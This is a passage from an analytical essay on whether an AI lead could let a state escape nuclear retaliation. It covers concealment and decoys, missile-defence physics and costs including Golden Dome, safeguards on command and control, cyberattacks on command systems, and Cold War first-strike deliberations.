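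Fetter and Sankaran give some technical reasons to think AI can help the hiders. Generative AI could produce realistic fake radio traffic, and a state could cheaply set up hundreds of decoy transmitters for each genuine one. Altering an image too slightly for a person to notice can also make a recognition program misidentify what is in it. Alterations designed to fool one program often work on others, so the hider can develop them on its own program without access to the attacker's. In 2020 researchers broke 13 recently proposed defences against such alterations.

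Most of this work used digital images, and disguising a real 100-ton vehicle on a road from several kinds of sensor is harder. Fetter and Sankaran also say that neither side has found a method that always works. The hider cannot be sure that its disguises will fool an AI it has never tested them against.

Still, the attacker must see through nearly every disguise on the first attempt. In 1991 American engineers had to modify the software of the Patriot missile defence system 11 times before it could cope with Iraqi missiles that were breaking up in flight, which Iraq had not intended. An attacker that met a similar surprise during a nuclear first strike would have no time to adapt.

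Hiding also creates problems, especially for communications. Long and Green doubt that a nuclear power would copy the Iraqi crews who relied on telephone lines and couriers, because its leaders would then have only slow and occasional contact with their launchers. A crew that stays off the radio is harder to find, but it may never receive the order to fire if an attack destroys the telephone lines.

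## Could retaliation be blocked, or the order to retaliate be stopped?

An attacker that failed to find every submarine and mobile launcher would have two more chances to avoid retaliation. It could shoot down the missiles that the surviving forces launched, or keep the launch order from reaching those forces.

Neither method has to be perfect if the attacker combines the two. If a first strike left Russia with 80 missile warheads, broken communications kept half of those from being launched, and defences stopped 90 per cent of the rest, about four would land. Defences far too weak to stop Russia's whole force might therefore look useful to a state that planned to strike first.

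### Hitting a warhead in space

A long-range missile's flight has three phases, and defences work differently in each. The durations below come from the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), in which a panel of physicists and engineers assessed whether the United States could stop one North Korean missile, or ten launched together.

| Phase | Duration | What helps the defence | What makes it hard |
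|---|---|---|---|
| Boost: the engines are burning | 3 to 5 minutes | The exhaust is bright, and all the warheads are still on one missile | An interceptor must already be close by |
| Midcourse: the warheads coast through space | 20 to 30 minutes | There may be time for more than one attempt | Decoys can look like warheads |
| Terminal: the warheads re-enter the atmosphere | under a minute | Air slows light decoys more than warheads | Each interceptor site protects only a small area |

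The only American system that protects the whole country from long-range missiles intercepts them in midcourse. It has 44 interceptors, 40 in Alaska and four in California, and each costs about $70 million. An interceptor releases a small vehicle that destroys the warhead by steering into it.

The warhead is only about a metre long, and the vehicle has to pick it out from the missile's spent final stage, other debris and any decoys. Space has no air to slow light objects more than heavy ones, so a metal-coated balloon travels as fast as a warhead. A state can make balloons that look like warheads, or enclose the warhead in a balloon so that it looks like a decoy.

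To improve its chances of a hit, the United States would fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead. A missile carrying one warhead and ten convincing balloons would present 11 possible targets. Firing four interceptors at each would use up all 44 interceptors, which cost about $3 billion. If the sensors misidentified the warhead as a balloon, firing more interceptors at the wrong object would not stop it.

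The panel found that the United States had spent about $400 billion on missile defence over more than 65 years without showing that any system works against realistic long-range threats. The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disputed the conclusions of an earlier edition of the report when it was published, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). The panel considered only North Korea, and it expects Russian and Chinese missiles to be much harder to stop. It also warns against drawing conclusions from Israel's success against shorter-range, conventional missiles, which is another problem with Leopold Aschenbrenner's example of the Iranian attack.

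### Why most orbital interceptors are out of reach

Destroying a missile during its boost phase avoids most of the decoy problem, because the missile has not yet released its decoys. Ground-based interceptors would usually be too far away to reach it in time. Interceptors in low orbit can pass over any country but cannot stay there, because they keep moving around the Earth.

An interceptor's reach is roughly

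*v × (t₁ − t₀)*,

where *v* is its speed, *t₁* is the last moment at which a hit would still save the target, and *t₀* is the moment the interceptor fires. The panel's example of a fast-burning missile is North Korea's Hwasong-18, which uses solid fuel. The defence needs about 45 seconds to detect the launch and work out where the missile is going, and must hit it within 165 seconds. An interceptor travelling at 4 km a second therefore has 120 seconds to cover at most 480 km.

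A circle with that radius covers about 720,000 square kilometres. The interceptors in the panel's example are spread between 45 degrees north and 45 degrees south, an area of about 360 million square kilometres, so on average only about one in 500 is within reach of any given launch site. The panel estimates that about three times as many interceptors are needed as this ratio implies, partly because they take time to accelerate and partly because coverage must have no gaps.

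This is where the often-repeated figure of 1,600 interceptors for one North Korean missile comes from. It is correct for a single Hwasong-18 if the system fires almost automatically. The same number would be enough to counter four Hwasong-15s, whose liquid-fuel engines burn for much longer.

| Missiles launched together from one area | Interceptors needed with no time to decide | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds to decide |
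|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Four Hwasong-15s | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

All these figures assume that every interceptor works and that the system does not try to protect Alaska or the northernmost American cities. The defence would need twice as many interceptors to aim two at each missile.

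The number of interceptors needed rises with the size of the salvo because the defence must have enough of them over the same place at the same time. If the rival launched its missiles more than about 200 seconds apart, new interceptors would move into position between launches, and the defence could treat each missile as a separate attack. Missiles launched from widely separated places would also come within reach of different interceptors. A state facing this defence would therefore do best to fire many missiles at once from a small area.

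China's new silos are already suited to overwhelming space-based interceptors. One field has 110 silos in about 800 square kilometres, according to *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026), a report for the Foreign Policy Research Institute. The report estimates that covering this field would take at least several thousand interceptors on the most optimistic assumptions, and tens of thousands on less generous ones. A first strike could greatly reduce the number needed if it destroyed most of the silos before China launched.

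Missiles from a surviving submarine would be harder to block, because it can fire many from one spot and the leading state may not know where it is. If it launched ten missiles that burned as fast as the Hwasong-18, the defence would again need at least 16,000 interceptors. Covering Arctic waters would take more, because orbits that pass near the poles spread the interceptors over about 40 per cent more of the Earth.

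These are large numbers, but they are no longer absurd. SpaceX's Starlink communications network already has more than 10,000 satellites.

### What a cheap interceptor would have to cost

Govind Pimpale's cost-exchange example assumed that one $100,000 interceptor could stop each $1 million missile. If each missile instead required 1,600 interceptors in orbit, the leader would spend $160 million to counter it, 160 times what the missile cost.

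A long-range missile probably costs more than $1 million. The American Physical Society's panel uses a figure of $20 million, based on an American silo missile. At that price, the leader would spend $8 on interceptors for every $1 its opponent spends on missiles, or $18 if it wants 30 seconds to decide. To break even without that decision time, the leader would need interceptors that cost $12,500 each, including launch.

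A leader with a far larger economy might accept a cost ratio of eight to one. Countering ten such missiles would cost it $1.6 billion, a small sum for a superpower. If the rival mistakenly added missiles where existing interceptors already covered them, the leader would spend nothing extra. So if Pimpale's price were attainable, cost alone would not rule out a large orbital shield.

But $100,000 is a very low price for an orbital interceptor. Stein and colleagues use $1.3 million, the lowest estimate they found, and consider even that unlikely. The panel assumes that each interceptor weighs about 400 kg and needs another 200 kg of power, communications and other supporting equipment. Launching that 600 kg would cost about $2.5 million at the $4,200 per kilogram that SpaceX charges for a Falcon 9 launch, and more than $500,000 even at SpaceX's own reported cost of about $857 per kilogram.

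An interceptor's price depends heavily on its weight. The contractor Booz Allen Hamilton has proposed interceptors of 40 to 80 kg, which would cost between $34,000 and $69,000 to launch at SpaceX's reported cost. The physicist David Wright thinks these designs are far too light. He estimates that the part that hits the missile would weigh 95 kg with its fuel and tank, not counting the rocket that carries it towards its target. Much cheaper launches could still make Pimpale's price possible. Elon Musk has said Starship, SpaceX's much larger rocket, will eventually cost $20 per kilogram to operate, which would cut the launch cost of a 600 kg interceptor to $12,000.

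The leader would also have to pay to replace about a fifth of these satellites each year, because air resistance in low orbit brings them down after about five years.

Laura Grego, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists who co-chaired the panel, is one of the best-known critics of such systems. She and her colleagues on the panel argue that the side adding missiles has the advantage. On older estimates of space costs, each additional $20 million missile could force the defence to spend about 1,000 times as much. The panel accepts that cheaper launches could cut the defence's costs tenfold or more, but a tenfold cut would still leave a ratio of about 100 to one. It also argues that a defence protects a country decisively only when it is nearly perfect, and that rivals start building more weapons as soon as they see it coming.

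### Golden Dome in late 2026

The United States is now trying to build part of such a system. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence against missile attacks of every kind, including those from Russia and China. The programme, now known as Golden Dome, has a much narrower first goal. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September that a first stage would combine existing systems by 2028. It would protect against an attack by a smaller state such as North Korea, or a surprise "decapitation" strike on American leaders. A second stage, planned for 2035, would add newer technology such as lasers.

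Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a system that fully met Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein says the CBO estimated the cost of a different system from the one he is building. The first stage is narrower than the system in the order, which supports his claim, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO on its plans.

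Most of the CBO's total is for interceptors in orbit. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* describes a constellation of 7,800 satellites at $22 million each, designed to engage ten missiles launched almost simultaneously. The first set would cost about $172 billion. Replacing a fifth of the satellites each year would cost another $34 billion, so over 20 years the replacements would cost far more than the first set.

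| Estimate | Interceptors or satellites | Threat | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | 7,800 | ten missiles | about $720 billion over 20 years |
| American Physical Society | 5,500 | ten liquid-fuel missiles, 30 seconds to decide | $100 billion to $180 billion at first |
| Union of Concerned Scientists | 40,000 | ten solid-fuel missiles | about $1 trillion at first |

The last row comes from the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome*, which rounds up the panel's figure of 36,000 interceptors. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* points out that even the CBO's $1.2 trillion system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack. The council supports better missile defences, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate this weakness.

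The orbital part is still at an early stage. Twelve companies are competing to develop interceptors for up to $3.2 billion in contracts and prizes. In August Guetlein said all 12 had passed the first round of ground tests. But at the end of November, according to CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*, officials removed SpaceX and two other firms from the software contest for poor results in that round. They also removed two firms from the group developing the technology to fire an interceptor from a spacecraft. SpaceX is still competing to build the hardware. Flight tests are due to begin in 2027.

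Funding was also uncertain. Congress had provided about $22.9 billion by April, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*. Trump requested another $18 billion for 2027, but in September the Senate's majority leader indicated that Congress was unlikely to provide it. Guetlein has told lawmakers that he does not know whether orbital interceptors are affordable in large numbers. "If we cannot do it affordably, we will not go into production," he said, as quoted in MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years*.

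Golden Dome is therefore weak evidence that a state can block retaliation. Its first stage might make an American second strike harder to prevent by protecting the people who would order it. The programme is better evidence of current costs. If the CBO's price per satellite is right, each one costs more than 200 times Pimpale's figure of $100,000.

### What AI could and could not improve

AI could help most by telling warheads from decoys. If a rival launched 80 surviving warheads, each with ten good decoys, the defence would face 880 objects and need 3,520 interceptors at four per object. An AI that correctly dismissed 95 per cent of the decoys would leave 120 objects and cut the number of interceptors needed to 480. At today's price, the interceptors would cost about $34 billion instead of about $246 billion.

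The AI would also have to recognise nearly all the warheads. If it mistook one of the 80 for a balloon, the defence would let that warhead through. The leader might also have no examples of the rival's decoys to train the AI on. The American Physical Society's panel notes that a state can test some balloons adequately indoors, where nobody else can observe them. The AI could still look for small differences in heat or motion, but the rival can deliberately vary these from one object to the next. The rival could also explode a nuclear weapon high above the Earth to interfere with the defence's radars and heat sensors.

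AI could shorten the delay before an interceptor is fired at a missile in its boost phase. Stein and colleagues consider delays of 45, 30 and 15 seconds, and think the shortest would require a technical breakthrough and a highly automated system. If the defence must hit a missile within 165 seconds, cutting the delay from 45 seconds to 15 gives an interceptor 150 seconds to reach it instead of 120. The area an interceptor can cover grows with the square of its flight time, so the number of interceptors needed would fall from 1,600 to roughly 1,000.

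A rival could undo this gain with a missile that burned faster. In 1990 the physicist Richard Garwin argued that the Soviet Union could build one that finished burning in 100 seconds if it accepted a lighter payload. By the same calculation, even a defence that fired after 15 seconds would need about 3,200 interceptors to stop one such missile. But the rival would first have to develop the new missile, and until then the leader's defence might work against its existing ones.

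A 15-second delay also leaves almost no time for a person to decide whether to fire. The system might attack a peaceful space launch, or waste interceptors on cheap rockets that the rival designed to look like missiles. AI could reduce these errors by recognising different kinds of rocket, but it would have data from only the first few seconds of flight.

Some of today's missiles are easier to stop. Russia's new Sarmat uses liquid fuel and probably burns for about four minutes. Stein and colleagues calculate that a constellation of interceptors sized for one Sarmat field could cost a few billion dollars on their cheapest assumptions. But their calculation allows the interceptors another 100 seconds after the engines stop, and by then the missile could have released most of its warheads.

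AI might also make interceptors cheaper to design and produce, though the launch costs would remain. AI cannot keep a satellite in low orbit above one country, and better software would not make an interceptor much faster, because more speed requires more fuel and so a heavier satellite.

Lasers would avoid part of this problem, because light arrives almost instantly and one laser could attack several missiles in turn. The panel cites an earlier estimate that a 3-megawatt laser could disable a solid-fuel missile from up to about 300 km away after 5 to 20 seconds. A laser in orbit with that range would be too far from most launches to reach them, and the most powerful US Navy laser mentioned in the panel's report has only a fiftieth of that power. The panel does not expect a laser that can stop a long-range missile to exist within 15 years. Much faster research might shorten that wait, so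 lasers are one of the more plausible ways an AI lead could help a state block retaliation.

The satellites would also be easy to find. A 1990 study by an American weapons laboratory, cited by Stein and colleagues, estimated that attacking undefended orbital interceptors with small ground-launched rockets would cost about a fortieth as much as the interceptors. The rockets that Russia and China have tested are probably much more expensive than those in the study. But a rival could open a gap in the constellation and fire its missiles through it, without destroying the rest.

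### Ways round a missile shield

A retaliating state can also deliver nuclear weapons without ballistic missiles. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the forum essay discussed earlier, lists torpedoes, stealth bombers and smuggling as methods that even a perfect missile shield would not stop. The American Physical Society's panel adds cruise missiles and short-range missiles fired from ships near the coast.

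Russia says it developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, partly to defeat American defences. Interceptors in orbit could not stop either weapon, because they need a bright rocket exhaust above the atmosphere to aim at. Poseidon travels under the sea, and Burevestnik flies low through the air.

The evidence for Burevestnik is stronger than it was a few years ago. Russia says the missile flew about 14,000 km in 15 hours in October 2025, and Norwegian military intelligence later confirmed the flight, according to the Ukrainian news report *Росія готує нові випробування ядерного "Буревісника"* (Focus.ua). An explosion during a test in 2019 killed five nuclear specialists. In August 2026 two Russian aircraft that track missile tests arrived at the Arctic site, a possible sign of another test according to The Insider's *Russia is preparing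 another test of its "flying Chornobyl" Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026).

The flight shows that the missile can stay in the air for a long time, but not that it can get past air defences. Its average speed was about 930 km/h, roughly that of an airliner, and fighters could shoot it down if they found it. But such a missile could approach from almost any direction, so the defending state would have to watch for low-flying missiles along all of its borders and coasts. The public evidence about Poseidon still comes mainly from Moscow. If Poseidon works, the defending state would need a separate underwater defence around each coastal city it wanted to protect.

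A first strike could still destroy Burevestnik launchers on land, or the few submarines that carry Poseidon while they are in port, and neither weapon would help if no one ordered its use. But a few surviving weapons could be enough, and the leading state would have to pay for air and underwater defences as well as its missile shield.

### Cutting off the order to retaliate

The leading state could instead attack its rival's command system before the rival launches any surviving missiles. A country has far fewer leaders and command posts than weapons, which might make this look easier, but nuclear powers have spent decades preparing for such an attack.

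Nuclear states have backups for people as well as for bunkers, aircraft and communications. If a president dies, for example, authority passes to a successor. The United States kept a command aircraft in the air continuously for nearly 30 years during the Cold War. It now keeps such aircraft ready on the ground, and some can relay orders to submarines or send launch commands to missiles in silos.

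Having several channels for sending the order to retaliate is more useful if they fail independently. If a state has five independent channels and an attack has a 90 per cent chance of cutting each one, the chance of cutting all five is about 59 per cent. To be 99.9 per cent sure of cutting all five, the attacker would need about a 99.98 per cent chance against each. The attacker's chances are much better if the channels share a weakness, such as the same software or a single person who must approve every order.

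According to the same forum essay, a decapitation strike would delay retaliation by minutes or hours but not prevent it. Even a short delay could help the attacker, which would no longer have to hit everything at once and could destroy silos and bomber bases that its first weapons had missed. The delay would help less against submarines. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that scanning the open ocean once a day would take 10,000 drones, so a fleet of that size could not complete even one search in a few hours.

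### Orders prepared in advance

Some states have arranged to retaliate even if nobody in the capital is left to give the order. A new British prime minister writes a letter by hand to the commander of each of the country's four missile submarines, with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the British government. Each letter stays in a safe on board. The instructions are secret, and officials destroy the letters unread when the prime minister leaves office. A prime minister could tell the commander to retaliate, hold fire, join an allied navy or use personal judgement.

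Before opening the letter, a commander has to establish that the government is gone. One of the checks is reportedly whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting, so an attacker that cut off all communications from Britain might help persuade the commander to open the letter. The attacker could not know what the letter said. Even if it thought there was only a one-in-four chance that the letter ordered retaliation, it would be risking a strike with about 40 warheads.

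In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union brought into service a system called Perimeter, which Western writers often call the "Dead Hand". As former Soviet officers have described it, leaders would switch the system on during a crisis. If it then lost contact with the high command and detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, authority to launch would pass to a small crew in a protected bunker. The crew could fire rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Accounts differ about how automatic the system was. Russian officials have said that it still exists, but little is publicly known about its present condition.

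Perimeter makes decapitation less useful, because killing the leaders could be part of what triggers retaliation. It may also have made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who trusted the system could wait to see whether a warning was false, knowing that the country could still retaliate if they died. But a fault in the sensors or communications during a crisis could pass the decision to a few isolated officers with very little information. The United States also had rockets that could broadcast launch orders, but it retired them in 1991.

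North Korea relies on a public threat, a 2022 law that calls for an immediate and automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. Outsiders don't know whether the country has the equipment or procedures to carry this out, but an attacker would have to consider the possibility.

### Cyberattacks on command systems

AI could also help an attacker disrupt a command system by hacking its computers. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, found that the models were getting better at attacking simulated networks. This is good evidence that AI can carry out a long series of technical steps with less human help, and it makes old assumptions about the cost and difficulty of cyberattacks less reliable.

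An AI model's success in attacking a simulated network is much weaker evidence about nuclear command. People who build a simulated network know how it works and can check whether an attack succeeded, and a model that fails there can try another approach. Nuclear command systems are largely separate from public networks, and some use old or specially made equipment that an outsider cannot obtain and study. An attacker that practised on the real system could alert its owner, who might change the system or treat the intrusion as preparation for war.

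An isolated system can still be vulnerable because its owner has to maintain it, buy parts and train people to use it. The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, damaged about a thousand machines at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant even though the plant's control network was separate from the internet. States are also replacing old command equipment with systems that contain more software. An AI far better than any human specialist might find weaknesses in these systems that their designers missed.

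But Stuxnet's makers had months to do damage, and the operation was worthwhile even though most of the plant's machines survived. An attack on nuclear command would have to stop nearly every surviving crew from receiving an order, starting at a chosen moment and lasting long enough for the attacker to find the remaining weapons. It would also have to deal with crews that already had their instructions, such as a handwritten letter in a submarine's safe, which no cyberattack could reach.

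An attacker would struggle to know in advance whether such an operation would work. It might confirm that it had entered one network but be unaware of a backup that the rival never used in peacetime. A partial failure could be worse for the attacker than no attack, because officers who suddenly lost their sensors or communications during a crisis might conclude that a nuclear strike had begun.

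## What happened when states believed they had, or faced, a first-strike advantage?

No state has ever tried to destroy another's nuclear arsenal in a first strike, so the evidence comes from a few cases in which leaders considered such an attack or feared one. Most involve the United States, partly because it had the advantage most often and partly because it has released so many of its records. Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, also warns that good historians look for what was particular to each case and so disappoint officials who want general lessons.

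A government may decide against a first strike because it expects the attack to fail, or because it would not want to attack even if success were certain. Better AI and more factories might overcome doubts about whether an attack would work, but would do much less to overcome a reluctance to kill millions of people without provocation.

### The American monopoly

For four years after 1945, only the United States had nuclear weapons, but it had very few. The figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*.

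| Year | American warheads |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |
| 1950 | 299 |
| 1955 | 2,422 |
| 1961 | 22,229 |

The early stockpile figures overstate how many bombs were ready to use. In April 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission warned President Truman that the supply of atomic bombs was inadequate. The Commission probably had parts for about seven bombs, none fully assembled. At the start of 1948 the Air Force had only about 30 bombers able to carry them.

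An American war plan of the time assigned 133 atomic bombs, more than twice the 1948 stockpile, to 70 Soviet cities. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, set up a committee to judge what such an attack would achieve. According to the historian David Holloway, the committee concluded in May 1949 that it would not defeat the Soviet Union.

*The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online forum discussion, starts from the guess that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons was a decisive strategic advantage. Some participants agree and think the United States could have stopped the Soviet Union from building a bomb but chose not to. Others reply that the new jet fighters could have shot down the slow American bombers, that the Soviet nuclear sites were secret and scattered, and that the Soviet army could have invaded Western Europe in response. The committee's finding supports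 the sceptics, because the monopoly was over by the time the United States had a few hundred bombs.

American leaders also misjudged how long their nuclear monopoly would last. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union could have a bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest, and most probably by mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one that August. American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the explosion, but according to the Modern War Institute's essay on AI and deterrence, some senior officials refused to believe the Soviet Union had tested a bomb until they saw more evidence.

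### Why Truman's government rejected preventive war

A preventive war is a war a state starts now because it expects to be weaker later. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for a time that the West should threaten war to force Moscow to accept international control of atomic energy. The historian Gian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread after 1945, but that American leaders often advocated it cryptically because it went against a national ideal of never striking first. The written record may therefore understate how many of them were sympathetic to the idea.

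American officials who spoke openly about attacking first got into trouble. In August 1950 the Navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel peace, and the administration disowned him. Days later the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week.

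The government had set out its reasons that April in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret review of policy towards the Soviet Union. *NSC 68* predicted that an atomic attack would do great damage but would not make Moscow surrender. Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and the long war that followed would wreck the Western European countries the United States was trying to protect.

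*NSC 68* also objected to a surprise attack on moral and political grounds that would apply even if the attack worked perfectly. It said many Americans would find such an attack repugnant, and even more people abroad would doubt that the war was just. After a victory, the United States would have to try to create a stable international order among people who resented how the war began. But if a Soviet attack was already on its way or about to begin, *NSC 68* called for the United States to strike first if possible.

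The Soviet Union was willing to confront the United States before it had any nuclear weapons. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* recounts that the Soviets blocked the land routes to West Berlin in June 1948. The United States supplied the city by air and sent bombers to Britain as a warning, though the bombers were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. Stalin kept a large army in Europe and gave the Soviet bomb programme almost unlimited resources. *NSC 68* acknowledged that the United States was unwilling to use its atomic superiority to threaten Moscow into an agreement.

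### Eisenhower's advantage

The United States was much better placed to attack by the mid-1950s. It had thousands of warheads, including hydrogen bombs, and hundreds of bombers that could reach the Soviet Union from overseas bases. The Soviet Union had about 200 warheads in 1955, by outside estimates, and few aircraft that could deliver them to American cities.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that American officials took preventive war far more seriously between 1949 and 1954 than their public statements suggested. They saw their nuclear lead as a "wasting asset" that would lose value as the Soviet arsenal grew. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that an endless arms race might force them to consider whether they had a duty to future generations to start a war at the best moment. The following year a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested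 deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet Union had many hydrogen bombs.

Eisenhower rejected preventive war, and by the end of 1954 his formal policy ruled it out. He asked his officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from central Germany to the Pacific starving and without a government. Like the objection in *NSC 68*, this one would have applied even if an attack had succeeded. He also had reason to doubt that an attack would succeed, because American intelligence still knew little about the Soviet interior.

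President Eisenhower opposed preventive war but left room for pre-emption, which means striking first because an enemy attack seems imminent. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bombers, reportedly told a government adviser in 1957 that if he saw the Soviet Union preparing to attack, he would destroy its aircraft before they took off, whatever the official policy was. If LeMay had misread Soviet movements, he might have started the kind of war Eisenhower opposed.

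### The first-strike study of 1961

In June 1961, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers until December to settle the status of West Berlin. If fighting had broken out and American troops had lost, President Kennedy would have had to consider using nuclear weapons, and he had only one plan for doing so.

That plan would have sent about 2,300 aircraft and missiles with some 3,400 weapons against military bases and cities across the communist world. It would have killed an estimated 108 million Soviets, 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Poles, according to the full title of Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011). The plan included attacks on China even if China had stayed out of the war.

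In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist working at the White House, offered a smaller alternative to the existing attack plan. He thought that plan was so large that the Soviet Union would see the attack coming and fire back. He examined whether a few low-flying bombers could slip under Soviet radar and destroy the weapons that could reach America.

Kaysen counted 88 aiming points. Of these, 46 were the home bases of long-range bombers, 26 were northern bases where the bombers would refuel, and 16 were at missile sites. The refuelling bases could be hit an hour later, which left 62 points for the first wave. Of those, 21 were close enough to another point for one bomber to hit both, so 41 bombers had to reach their targets. Kaysen assumed that a quarter would be lost on the way, which meant sending 55. The first wave's bombs would all fall within 15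 minutes, and they might kill fewer than a million Soviet people.

Kaysen thought the raid had a "fair probability" of substantial success, but he listed many ways it could go wrong. Some Soviet missile sites might be undiscovered, bombers might have moved to other airfields or already be in the air, and missile submarines might be at sea. If even a few megatons reached American cities, between 5 and 13 million people would die, and his study assumed that each Soviet intercontinental missile carried seven megatons.

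The odds of hitting every missile site look poor even on the planners' own numbers. The existing war plan assumed an average 87 per cent chance that at least one weapon would explode at each aiming point. If that figure applied independently to each of the 16 missile aiming points, the chance of hitting them all would be about 11 per cent (0.87¹⁶).

*New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (William Burr, 2001) describes how the idea reached the president. On 19 September Kennedy's military adviser, General Maxwell Taylor, gave him a summary of the study and then drew up questions for General Thomas Power, who now commanded the bombers (Taylor, *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer, September 19*). One concerned the medium-range missiles facing Europe. If the first wave spared them, they could destroy allied cities, but adding them to the target list might make the attack too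 big to be a surprise. Others concerned what would happen if the bombers took off on a false alarm, and whether the president could stop the attack once it had started.

Power met Kennedy the next day. He doubted the latest intelligence, which estimated that the Soviet Union had only about 20 launch pads for intercontinental missiles. He advised that if nuclear war was inevitable, the United States should strike first once it had located the key Soviet nuclear targets. Kennedy didn't comment on this advice, according to Burr, but asked how quickly the Soviet Union could fire its missiles.

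A week later he was told that it would take 5 to 10 minutes if the crews were on alert and the missiles were fuelled, but could take up to three hours if everything was on routine standby. Kaysen's 15-minute raid might therefore have caught the missiles in peacetime but missed them in the kind of crisis that would have led Kennedy to order it.

General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended the existing plan and offered Kennedy no limited option. By then Kennedy and Khrushchev were exchanging private letters, and on 17 October Khrushchev dropped his deadline. Four days later Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, said in a speech that the United States had so much retaliatory power that a Soviet attack would be "self-destruction".

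An article in The American Prospect (1994) describes an earlier meeting, on 20 July 1961, at which officers briefed Kennedy on a nuclear surprise attack set in late 1963. The article cites the briefing as evidence that the military expected a period in which America could strike first. But the committee that gave the briefing regularly studied Soviet attacks on the United States, and the surviving notes do not make clear which side was attacking. The article also says America had 185 intercontinental missiles, while Kaysen lists 79. The larger number probably includes submarine and medium-range missiles.

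At a later briefing, in September 1963, Kennedy asked whether American losses would be unacceptable even if the United States attacked first. The general presenting the study said yes, and agreed that the two countries had reached a nuclear stalemate. The United States still had several times as many weapons, but that advantage was no longer enough to disarm the Soviet Union.

### The weaker side moves its missiles

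Khrushchev had spent years boasting of missiles he did not have, and he learned from Gilpatric's speech that Washington knew. Many historians think this was one reason he secretly sent medium-range missiles to Cuba in 1962. He already had plenty of them, and from Cuba they could reach much of the United States. A rival threatened by a leader in AI might respond similarly, by moving weapons it already has to a new and dangerous place.

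During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States had about 17 times as many long-range warheads as the Soviet Union, according to a later estimate by Robert McNamara, the defence secretary at the time. Kennedy still offered a compromise that included secretly withdrawing American missiles from Turkey. *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* (Preble and Ruiz, 2026) argues that leaders in such crises saw nuclear superiority as irrelevant or as a source of dangerous pressure. The paper opposes an American build-up, and other scholars credit superiority with helping to make Khrushchev withdraw. Statistical studies of nuclear coercion have not settled the matter.

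The crisis also came closer to nuclear use than either leader knew. American ships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo. According to later accounts, its captain considered firing the torpedo, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. The Americans did not know that the torpedo was nuclear, so they could not have included it in any calculation of the balance between the two arsenals.

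### Plans to stop China's bomb

China was a more tempting target in 1963 because it had no nuclear weapons to fire back. American officials had worried about its future power for some time. Documents collected by Temple University include an Air Force general's February 1961 memorandum on the subject.

In July 1963 Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials also considered bombing, sabotage and an attack by Taiwanese commandos.

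A State Department study argued against attacking China's nuclear sites because the Americans might not have found all the important ones, so an attack might only delay the programme. The study also predicted that a small Chinese arsenal would make little difference to the military balance. On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack, though they left open the possibility of acting with the Soviet Union. China exploded its first bomb a month later.

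The doubts about intelligence were justified. In August, American analysts had thought a test unlikely before the end of the year. They had also expected the bomb to use plutonium, but China used enriched uranium, which meant its programme was further along than they had realised.

Of these cases, China in 1964 comes closest to testing what a government would do if nuclear retaliation were impossible, and the United States did not attack. But Johnson had an election in November, China had a huge army, and his advisers could assume they had years to deal with the problem. The case shows that a government can pass up an attack that carries no risk of nuclear retaliation, but not what it would do if it believed its rival was about to become a mortal threat.

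The Soviet Union considered a similar attack five years later. In March 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought on an island in the Ussuri River, which marks part of their border. By then China had perhaps a few dozen warheads, but no missile that could reach Moscow. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union bombed China's nuclear sites. Soviet officials sounded out other governments too.

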